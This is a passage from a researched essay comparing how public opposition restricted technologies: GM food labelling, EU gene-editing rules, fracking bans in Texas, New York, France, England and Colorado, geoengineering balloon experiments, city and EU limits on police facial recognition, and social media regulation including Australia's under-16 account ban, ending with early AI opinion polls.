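Vermont's brief period of mandatory labelling suggests that the industry had less to fear from labels than it thought. In *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country and found that opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% after the labels appeared. Mohorčich cites research showing that people are more critical of GM food where labels are compulsory, but that could easily be because people who are already critical demand labels. Labels may harm a product only when shops are already looking for a reason to drop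 it.

### Why Europe and the United States differed

The most popular explanation is trust in regulators. It explains why the alarm spread so fast in Europe, where BSE had discredited food regulators just before the GM soybeans arrived, while Americans mostly trusted the Food and Drug Administration. But it cannot explain why GM maize succeeded in the United States and GM potatoes did not, since Americans had the same regulators for both. A general European dislike of risk is an even weaker explanation. David Vogel shows in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health and the environment were often stricter than Europe's until about 1990.

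Supply chains are a much better explanation for what happened to GM potatoes and wheat. GM crops did well where the buyer was a feed merchant or an oil mill, but badly where a well-known company sold the food to the public. Supermarkets in Europe were more powerful and sold more own-brand food, so pressure on a few companies there affected a much larger share of the market.

Timing also mattered. American farmers were already making money from GM seed when the controversy arrived, so a ban would have had hundreds of thousands of organised opponents. In Europe almost nobody had planted it, so protesters only had to persuade governments to withhold permission.

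Some economists suspect that protectionism explains why European policy differed so much from American policy. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in 2003 that European farmers could be better off under the moratorium, because GM seed helped their American competitors more than it would help them. The continued imports of GM feed fit this theory well, since livestock farmers wanted cheap soya and few Europeans grew any. But farmers did not start the supermarket withdrawals, and feed could equally have been exempted because shoppers never saw the soya. Protectionism is a more convincing explanation for why the restrictions lasted than for why they began.

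Activists had been criticising genetic engineering on both continents since the 1970s without much success, so their effort alone was not enough. BSE helped them by frightening the public, and they could put their case to the supermarkets. But without the protesters, shoppers might never have learned that the soybeans were in their food. Harrison's view that protest made Europe's halt considerably more likely seems reasonable on this evidence.

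### Gene editing in Europe

Newer techniques can make a small change to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The result is often indistinguishable from a natural mutation, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fell under the law on GM organisms. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of getting European approval for a GM crop at several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. The law's supporters can hardly have wanted to favour these companies, since many protesters had objected to them.

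On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that divides gene-edited plants into two categories and loosens the rules for one of them. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as ordinary plants once officials have checked them, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which reprints the European Parliament's announcement. Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide from this category. Those and more heavily altered plants stay under the old GM law, which requires risk assessments, and member states can still ban farmers from growing them.

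The European Commission says the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and that the old rules cover every gene-edited plant until then. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reported in September that Slovakia's government and a group led by a German organic plant breeder have both sued to overturn it (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he was worried about health and that the whole thing was just business, Týden.cz reported.

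If the regulation survives, it will also make it harder for shoppers to reject gene-edited food as they rejected genetically modified food in the 1990s. According to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules*, seed bags in the lightly regulated category must carry a label, but the food will not, and member states cannot opt out of allowing the crops to be grown. A supermarket that wants to avoid gene-edited food will need a guarantee from its suppliers, which laboratory tests often will not be able to confirm.

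## Fracking and geoengineering, 2010 to 2026

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure so that the rock cracks and releases oil or gas. It made the United States the world's largest producer of both, but it also brought rigs, lorries and fumes into places where people lived. Supermarkets and shoppers could not refuse fracked gas as they had refused GM food, because it is the same as any other gas once it is in the pipe, so opponents had to stop it at the well. American towns began banning fracking around 2010. Some later bans in the United States and Europe have lasted more than a decade, but one of the best known lasted seven months.

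### Denton, Texas

In 2014 Denton, a university city north of Dallas, had about 123,000 people and 277 gas wells, some close to homes and schools. Residents first sought stricter rules, and in 2013 the city raised the minimum distance between wells and houses from 1,000 to 1,200 feet. But some sites already had permits that never expired, and one company drilled within 200 feet of homes. The city sued, then gave up when a judge refused to order a temporary halt. Cathy McMullen, the nurse who led the campaign, told The Texas Tribune's *Dissecting Denton* (2014) that she probably wouldn't have got involved if an early well near her house had been farther down the road.

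In 2014 the campaigners in Denton, Texas, collected nearly 2,000 signatures and put a fracking ban on the ballot. Energy companies paid for almost all of the campaign against it, which raised more than $700,000, roughly ten times what the supporters had. Chevron and Occidental contributed although neither had a gas well in Denton, so they were presumably more worried that other cities would follow than about the city's gas. KCUR's *Voters In Texas City Approve Ban On Fracking* (2014) reported that the ban passed in November with 58.64% of the vote. The Texas Tribune calculated that it would have passed by 412 votes without anybody under 30, although some in the industry blamed students for the result.

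A smaller spending advantage had been enough to defeat food labelling in California two years earlier. But Denton's voters had lived beside gas wells for years, so they could learn little about the noise from television advertisements. Most also had no royalties to lose, because energy companies and other large corporations owned about 80% of the gas under the city by value.

The state's land office sued at 7:51 the next morning, and the Texas Oil and Gas Association sued later that day. The land commissioner argued that the ban would hurt schoolchildren because gas royalties help fund Texas schools, though the state's own minerals in Denton were worth only $45,000. The ban took effect in December while the lawsuits went ahead.

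The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 40* gave the state exclusive control of oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate traffic, noise, lights and reasonable distances from houses, but only if a prudent company could extract its gas fully and economically. The bill passed the House by 125 votes to 20 in April 2015 and the Senate by 24 to 7 in May, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 18 May. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that week that Denton would no longer enforce its fracking ban. Vantage Energy resumed fracking there on 1 June, and on 17 June the council voted 6 to 1 to repeal the ban, hoping to undercut the lawsuits. Oklahoma had passed a similar preemption law on 29 May, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

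Denton's campaigners may have left other Texas towns worse off. About 60 had rules limiting drilling, according to Insurance Journal's *Denton, Texas Officials Repeal Voter-Approved Fracking Ban* (2015), and the new law applied to them all. Under it, courts would presume a rule reasonable only if it had been in force for five years without stopping production. Legislators introduced the law in response to Denton's vote, though the industry might eventually have won a similar one anyway.

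### New York and France

New York had allowed no shale gas development since 2008, while it studied the effects. Dozens of towns had already passed bans or moratoriums when the state's highest court ruled in June 2014 that towns could use zoning to keep fracking out. That December, six weeks after Denton's vote, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a permanent statewide ban.

Officials gave health and economic reasons for the ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New York bans fracking*. The health commissioner, Howard Zucker, said there was not enough evidence to prove or disprove that fracking harmed people, but that what he had read gave him pause. The environment commissioner, Joseph Martens, thought the economic case for fracking was weak because gas was cheap and local bans had helped leave little land available for drilling. He calculated that those bans and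 planned state restrictions already closed 63% of New York's share of the Marcellus Shale, the main gas-bearing rock, according to ProgramBusiness' *Citing Health Risks, Cuomo Bans Fracking in New York State*.

It's less clear that most New Yorkers wanted the ban. Protesters followed Cuomo around the state, and the public sent in more than 260,000 comments, most of them urging severe limits or a ban. But people who write to a regulator are not a random sample. Barclay Damon, a law firm that has an oil and gas practice and is critical of the ban, maintains that polls were evenly split and that the remaining 37% of the shale was a vast area. Tanya Heikkila and Chris Weible, who surveyed politically active New Yorkers in 2013, found very few moderates. In *Fracking resolution in New York*, published in The Conversation, they write that opponents were better organised than supporters, and that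 the state had less shale than its neighbours and had never depended much on oil and gas. Cuomo could therefore side with the more active group without closing an existing industry.

New York's fracking ban has survived so far. The legislature wrote it into law in 2020 and extended it to fracking with carbon dioxide in 2024. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul said she had rejected pressure from President Trump to lift it. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, promised to bring fracking back and cut utility bills in half, according to Newsday, and lost in November by about 20 points. *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026) describes a campaign mostly about the cost of living and Trump, so the result wasn't a referendum on gas. A more serious threat to the ban may be a federal lawsuit by a family who own minerals under 164 acres and argue that the state has taken their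 property without paying for it.

New York still uses fracked gas. In a complaint quoted in Barclay Damon's *High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing in New York State* (2026), the family points out that the state buys much of its gas from Pennsylvania, where fracking is legal. The ban kept wells away from New Yorkers who objected to them but did much less to address concerns about the climate.

France acted sooner and faster. Its government issued permits to explore for shale gas in 2010, and large protests began in the south early the next year. On 13 July 2011 parliament banned fracking and revoked the permits that depended on it. Schuepbach Energy, an American company that lost two permits, challenged the law, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2013-346 QPC of 11 October 2013* (2013) upheld it. By then the Socialist François Hollande had replaced the conservative president under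 whom the law passed. According to an official reply published by the Assemblée nationale, Hollande promised that nobody would explore for shale gas while he was in office.

France banned fracking even though it had firmly resisted protests against its nuclear reactors. A state monopoly had backed the reactors, but no French company yet earned anything from shale gas. Landowners did not stand to gain either, because the state owns the minerals. The reactors also made gas less necessary.

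### England's moratorium

Lancashire County Council refused the company Cuadrilla permission to frack near Blackpool in 2015, but the national government overruled it the next year, as Texas had overruled Denton. Cuadrilla started fracking in October 2018. In August 2019 the fracking caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake that people felt across the area. The regulator concluded that it could not predict how strong such tremors would be, and the government imposed a moratorium in November, less than six weeks before a general election.

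The earthquake was probably the immediate cause, though the election must have made the decision easier. Local opposition had a slower effect. The BBC's *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently* lists tremors, planning delays, lawsuits and persistent protests among the industry's problems. Because of these delays, companies had fracked only three shale wells in Britain by 2019, and very few jobs depended on the technique when ministers made their decision.

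Liz Truss lifted the moratorium in September 2022, soon after becoming prime minister. Many of her MPs rebelled when Labour forced a vote on fracking in October. She resigned the next day, though mainly because her budget had alarmed the financial markets. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days.

Labour won the 2024 election and promised a permanent ban on fracking, but its Energy Independence Bill is narrower. Drill or Drop's *Energy bill "fails to ban fracking"* reports that the bill, which had its main opening debate in the House of Commons on 2 December 2026, would stop the government issuing new onshore oil and gas licences. Companies with existing licences would remain under the moratorium, which a later government could lift. The moratorium also covers only high-volume fracking, and Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026)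 reports that ministers declined in September to ban lower-volume fracking. Onshore wells of all kinds produced only 0.96% of Britain's gas in 2024.

### Colorado's Proposition 112

Voters in Longmont, Colorado, banned fracking in 2012, but the state supreme court struck the ban down in 2016 because it conflicted with state law. Campaigners then tried a statewide ballot measure, Proposition 112, which would have kept new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and streams. The existing minimum was 500 feet from most houses. State regulators estimated that the measure would close about 85% of non-federal land in Colorado to new drilling.

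The industry's campaign committee raised around $40 million, some of which it spent on another measure on the same ballot, while supporters of Proposition 112 had less than $2 million. Both main candidates for governor opposed Proposition 112, which lost in November 2018 by 55% to 45%. Money probably mattered, but a proposal to close most of the state to an industry employing tens of thousands of people would have struggled anyway.

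The losing side still got part of what it wanted. Democrats won control of the legislature in the same election, and in 2019 they gave local governments more power over drilling sites and told the state regulator to put health and safety first. The regulator then required wells to be at least 2,000 feet from homes, with exceptions, under a rule that took effect in 2021. In 2024 a state senate committee rejected a bill that even some environmental groups opposed, which would have stopped new permits by 2030, according to The Daily Climate's *Colorado Senate dismisses a proposal to halt new oil and gas projects*. Colorado remains one of the largest oil-producing states.

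### Why some bans lasted

| Place | Industry at the time of the decision | Position of the higher government | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | 277 wells; Texas produced about a quarter of US gas | Hostile to the ban | Repealed after seven months |
| New York | No large shale industry | Shared the towns' opposition | Ban in force since 2014 |
| France | No shale production | Turned against fracking within months | Ban in force since 2011 |
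| England | Three fracked shale wells | First overruled the county, then changed its mind | Moratorium since 2019, with a break in 2022 |
| Colorado | About 50,000 oil and gas wells | Opposed bans, later accepted stricter rules | Measure defeated; 2,000-foot rule |

The strength of public hostility explains little of this. Nearly 59% of Denton's voters supported a ban, while New Yorkers may have been evenly divided, yet only New York's ban survived. The amount of gas in the ground doesn't explain it either. France had much more recoverable shale gas than Britain or Germany, according to the European University Institute's *Two important cases of the French Constitutional Council*, but still banned fracking first.

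The number of people already making money from gas was a better guide. People who receive wages, taxes or royalties from working wells will lobby the state legislature, which can usually overrule a town. Fewer people will defend gas that hasn't been developed. Local bans on data centres raise the same legal question, and the outcome again depends on what the state or federal government will allow.

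None of these limits noticeably reduced American output. US gas production rose by about three-quarters between 2010 and 2023, and crude oil production more than doubled. Low prices had a much larger effect on drilling than voters did. When oil prices collapsed after the summer of 2014, the number of active US rigs fell by nearly four-fifths in under two years.

Europe's bans may not have prevented much production either. Poland's government welcomed shale companies, which drilled about 70 test wells, found the rock disappointing and had mostly left by 2016. British shale is heavily broken up by faults, which makes gas harder to extract and earthquakes more likely. French and English voters may well have stopped an industry that would have failed anyway, although nobody can be sure without drilling.

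### Two balloon experiments

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But the benefits would be spread over the whole world, and no company could easily charge for them, so universities did most of the early work.

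In September 2011, British researchers on a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) announced plans to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose to it. The experiment would have tested the engineering without affecting the climate. After two weeks of bad press, the organisers postponed the flight to allow more consultation. The same day, the campaigning organisation ETC Group published an open letter opposing the experiment, which more than 50 groups eventually signed.

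The researchers cancelled the flight the following spring. Matthew Watson, who led the project, blamed the lack of agreed rules for such experiments and a conflict of interest, since engineers involved had applied for a patent on a similar balloon system. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who followed the project closely, writes in *Experiment Earth* (2015) that the team made the decision itself. Campaigners therefore deserve only some of the credit. But the team's reasons were not entirely separate from public opinion, since the patent was a serious problem partly because critics already suspected that somebody would profit from controlling the weather.

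There is a stronger case that public pressure limited Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment). Its researchers wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight from northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups sent a letter demanding that Harvard cancel. They warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami.

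Within about five weeks, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, pulled out, and Harvard's own advisory committee recommended a delay. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The project's leader, Frank Keutsch, said it was time to focus on other research. That may well have been true after three years of delay, but the letter seems to have caused the delay. The objectors had little formal power over Harvard, but they only needed to persuade a launch company and a cautious committee, neither of which would lose much by stopping.

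Scientists' own doubts also helped opponents of geoengineering. AI Impacts notes that only a minority of climate scientists supported research into it, so campaigners did not face a united profession. It also points out that the opponents' argument is circular, because they object to experiments on the grounds that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but small experiments are one way to find out. Campaigners can fairly reply that a harmless test may make a dangerous programme more likely.

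Even so, research continued, and in 2025 a British government agency announced nearly £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Stopping two flights was a modest result compared with New York's fracking ban, but it was also far easier. SPICE and SCoPEx had no customers or shareholders, so the universities could drop them without closing a business. Texas would have lost wages and tax revenue if bans like Denton's had spread. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo among researchers would restrain AI in the same way, because so many people have already built careers on AI.

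### State bans and aircraft trails

Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. It also required airports to report aircraft carrying geoengineering equipment. No known programme to dim sunlight was operating in any of these states.

Many supporters believed the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that the white lines behind aircraft are chemicals that the government sprays in secret. The lines are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. In a 2016 survey of 77 atmospheric scientists and geochemists, 76 said they had found no evidence of a secret spraying programme. But *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (2017), by Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner, reported a national poll in which about 10% of Americans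 called the theory completely true and another 20 to 30% called it somewhat true. During Tennessee's debate, Senator Frank Niceley told colleagues that he had photographs of X shapes in the sky over his house.

Better reasons to oppose geoengineering include possible changes in rainfall and the rapid warming that could follow if it stopped suddenly. But legislators did not have to settle those questions, because the bans threatened hardly any local jobs. The bans resemble Montana's 1978 restrictions on nuclear power, which passed easily in a state with no reactors.

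Private money may make future limits on geoengineering harder to pass. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons in Mexico that each carried less than 10 grams of sulphur, and the Mexican government announced a ban within weeks of the news. Make Sunsets had raised $750,000. In 2025 a second company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million to develop particles and equipment that it hopes to sell to governments.

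## Facial recognition and social media, 2018 to 2026

A company needs no permit to release an app, so opponents of software have no well or reactor site to fight over. But the police buy facial recognition with public money, so city councils could forbid it, and more than a dozen American cities did. Social media companies did not depend on government customers, and Congress questioned their executives for years but passed few laws. Australia imposed a broader limit by raising the minimum age for an account to 16, although most Australian children under that age still use social media.

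### The city bans

Facial recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored faces. A phone does this to check whether the person holding it is its owner. The police mostly want to identify an unknown person by searching a whole database, which is called one-to-many matching.

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) reported that the supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the law containing the ban, which also made every department write rules for its surveillance equipment. Mehrotra's *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019) traces the law to the wrongful arrest of a driver, Denise Green, which led the city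 to start re-examining its policy in 2014. The mistake in her case came from a number-plate reader, not from facial recognition.

San Francisco's ban exempted the airport and the port, left businesses free to use the software, and let the police use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The supervisors had to amend the ban within months because it technically covered city employees' iPhones.

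Most Americans probably did not want such bans. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* cited polling in which California voters strongly opposed biometric surveillance of the public, but the group was campaigning for the law. In a national Pew survey in 2019, 56% of adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. The councils that passed bans were mostly in liberal cities with active civil liberties groups. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed San Francisco in 2019, and Boston did in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that September, also barring private businesses from using the software in places open to the public.

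### Three company announcements

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to the police. In June, Amazon employees objected to the sales in an open letter, and Google said it would not renew a Pentagon contract its staff had protested against. Investors also put proposals about Rekognition to Amazon's annual meeting, but the company kept selling it.

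That changed within days of the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd in May 2020. The ACLU had by then campaigned for two years, as it pointed out in its response to Amazon's announcement (ACLU, 2020).

| Company | What it announced in June 2020 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | It would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition software | Signed a British government contract in 2023 that includes face matching |
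| Amazon | A one-year pause in police use of Rekognition | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021, and it still applied in May 2026 |
| Microsoft | No sales to American police until a national law "grounded in human rights" | Still bars use by or for American police |

In a letter to Congress on 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) quotes the letter. The words "general purpose" became important in 2023, when IBM agreed to build a £54.7 million biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, as Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* revealed. The system's later stages would let immigration officials and the police search a database of faces, a kind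 of search IBM had described in September 2020 as the one most likely to serve mass surveillance. IBM denied breaking its promise, arguing that the system could not pick faces out of a crowd on video. By then the letter had disappeared from IBM's website, according to TechSpot.

Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause on police use of facial recognition would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Campaigners called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Yet it has lasted more than six years. The terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still forbid police departments to compare faces in criminal investigations, but allow them to search for missing persons.

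The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in criminal investigations, which suggests the pause doesn't cover all such agencies. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the project involved facial recognition.

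Microsoft gave up the least, since it had no American police customers for its facial recognition software when it promised not to sell it to police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). But it now also forbids police anywhere in the world to use its software for live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras.

No national law followed the companies' pledges of restraint, but that alone doesn't show that the pledges absorbed the pressure for one. A police reform bill before Congress at the time would have banned facial recognition on federal officers' body cameras, Michigan Public (2020) reported. The House passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. The parties disagreed mainly over other parts of the bill, such as how easily people could sue police officers, so the pledges probably didn't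 cause it to fail. They also didn't stop police from using the technology, because specialist firms kept selling it. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with it.

### Loosened bans and ways around them

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in murders, the council let detectives request searches when investigating violent crimes. Virginia made a similar reversal at state level. A 2021 law stopped local police from using the software without the legislature's permission, which the legislature gave a year later with some conditions.

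San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before the supervisors approve a policy. Fear of crime had grown since 2019, and the mayor, London Breed, campaigned for the measure while seeking re-election. People worried about burglary may feel more strongly than those worried about surveillance, so a ban on a police tool is vulnerable whenever crime becomes a leading issue.

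Some officers got around the rules. In 2024 The Washington Post found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. A year later it reported that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending officers live alerts when it recognised wanted people, which even the loosened law did not allow. The police chief suspended the alerts after the newspaper began asking about them.

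City bans also do not restrict federal agents. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, up from 19 a year earlier, and FedScoop reports that they include facial recognition. Immigration officers also began scanning people's faces on the street with a phone app in 2025. Courts have sometimes done more than city councils to limit the technology. Software matched Robert Williams's driving licence photo to a blurry image, which led Detroit police to arrest him for a theft he had not committed. He sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

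### What the European Union prohibits

The EU's AI Act, a broad law on artificial intelligence, has banned one use of facial recognition since 2 February 2025. Police may not identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical traits, for instance by connecting street cameras to a list of wanted people. The law allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
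- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did.

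The Act allows later searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. The distinction between live and later searches matters a great deal to the police, but perhaps not to the public. Kieslich and Lünich described one of four uses of the technology to each of 983 Germans, varying whether the search was live and whether it was meant to catch criminals or protect a public event. Neither difference changed how strongly people supported a ban. People who expected the software to discriminate were much more likely to want one. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent Germans in general, but the result suggests that the line between live and later searches came from negotiation. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to ban live identification outright, and national governments then insisted on exceptions.

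Hungary tested the ban almost immediately, when its parliament let police use facial recognition in March 2025 to identify people who attended prohibited events, including Pride marches. Civil liberties groups argued that the system could identify marchers so quickly that it was effectively live. Because the ban depends on the time between a photograph and a search, governments have room to argue that it does not cover their systems.

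### Years of hearings about social media

Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress for two days in 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. That year, Pew found that 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of large technology companies. By 2020, 64% thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and more hearings followed.

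Public concern led to few federal statutes. A 2018 law made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, but concern about China drove that law, and public support for a ban had been falling. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2.

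The public agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about what to do. Democrats often wanted companies to remove more falsehoods and abuse, while many Republicans thought they already removed too much. A majority for "more regulation" therefore didn't mean a majority for any particular bill. Even the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required companies to protect children from certain harms, failed. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

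### Oversight boards, parental controls and advertisements

Facebook responded to criticism of its decisions about users' posts by creating an Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. The company funds the board through a trust and must obey its rulings on individual posts, but can reject its advice on general policy. The board has overruled Facebook many times, but it has no authority over whether the company designs its apps to keep teenagers scrolling.

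Parental controls addressed that complaint more directly. Instagram introduced them in 2022, and in 2024 it began putting teenagers into accounts with stricter settings. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and several campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, which Meta disputed. Most of the companies also set a minimum age of 13, but many checked it only by asking for a date of birth, according to an Australian government report summarised by Medianet (2025).

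Facebook also asked for regulation. Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in a 2019 newspaper article, and in 2021 the company pointed out in advertisements that Congress had not passed comprehensive internet regulations for 25 years. Its parent company, now called Meta, later advertised for laws requiring app stores to get parents' approval before a teenager downloads an app, which would put much of the work on Apple and Google. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025. A company may give up little by supporting regulation if Congress is deadlocked or if the rule mainly burdens somebody else.

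### Australia's minimum age

Australia's parliament passed its law in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it, with votes from both main parties. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Children and parents face no penalty, as CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* explains. The original maximum fine for platforms was A$49.5 million.

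The government counted more than 5 million accounts deleted under Australia's social media ban by June 2026, and Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused, and some children opened new ones.

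*Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, reports on an ongoing two-year study of more than 4,000 children and family members. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with a social media account fell from 52% before the law to 42% in March 2026. More than eight in ten still used social media, most of them as often as before, and parents knew less about what their children were doing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Stanciuc's *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026) cites a separate study, which found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were using social media about six months into the ban.

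Some of that use is legal, because the law restricts accounts rather than viewing, and a child can watch YouTube without logging in. But account ownership, which the law was supposed to end, fell by only ten points, and the regulator blamed poor age checks.

The government responded in June with plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand companies' internal documents, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026). Reddit is challenging the law, arguing that it restricts political communication. The government's lawyer told the High Court in November that any restriction was modest and justified.

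Other governments acted before the results were known. Since March 2026, Brazil has required under-16s' accounts to be linked to a parent's account. Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts on platforms it considers high-risk the same month. Denmark's main parties agreed on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026. Malaysia and Spain announced plans for a minimum age of 16.

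### Why this demand succeeded

Campaigners had found victims whom people were reluctant to argue with. Emma Mason, whose 15-year-old daughter killed herself after being bullied online, spoke alongside the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at a United Nations event in 2025. Adults who complained about political lies or lost privacy had never had such a sympathetic spokesperson, and the parties disagreed about their complaints.

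An age limit was also easy to understand. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reported that the government defended the law, which teenagers were evading, by comparing it to the minimum drinking age. In 2024, over 140 researchers and child welfare specialists had signed a letter calling a ban too blunt. They wanted rules on how companies design their products, which might have helped children more but would have been much harder to explain to voters.

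Parents gave the campaign organised support. Many had felt unable to refuse their child an app that every classmate had, and a law could solve that problem for all of them at once. A petition to raise the minimum age to 16 gathered more than 100,000 signatures. News Corp, the country's largest newspaper group, also campaigned for the change. It was in a commercial dispute with Meta, which had announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. The campaign might have succeeded without the newspapers, but probably not as quickly.

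Australian politicians could see that banning under-16s from social media would be popular. In a YouGov poll, support for the ban rose from 61% in August 2024 to 77% in November, and the opposition had promised one before the government did. Labor won the 2025 election easily, but the result is little evidence of the ban's effect on votes because both sides supported it. The platforms had few Australian employees to defend them, much as France had no shale gas workers to defend that industry in 2011. In the United States, the companies were large employers and could challenge state age limits under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judges blocked several of those laws.

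### How long the law took

| Limit | Starting point | Binding law | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police ban | ACLU campaign against Amazon's sales, May 2018 | Passed May 2019 | 1 year |
| EU ban on live police identification | European Parliament calls for a ban, October 2021 | In force February 2025 | 3 years |
| General US regulation of social media | 51% want more regulation of technology companies, 2018 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 7 years |
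| Australia's minimum age | 61% support a ban, August 2024 | Passed November 2024, in force December 2025 | 3 months to pass, 16 to take effect |

These estimates are rough. The first two don't start from majority concern, because there is little evidence that most people wanted a ban. For facial recognition, a motivated minority persuaded councils and legislators before most people had thought much about the subject.

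The Australian figure understates how long the process took. Pollsters asked about a ban only after politicians had begun proposing one, and by then parents had worried about social media for years. The ban came into force about four years after Haugen's leak in 2021. By then most Australian children aged 10 to 15 were using the platforms, which is one reason the law has been hard to enforce.

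## What polls on AI show, 2018 to 2026

In a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, 82% agreed that AI or robots needed careful management (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A European Union survey had found much the same in 2017. The statement was easy to agree with because it mentioned no particular rule or downside.

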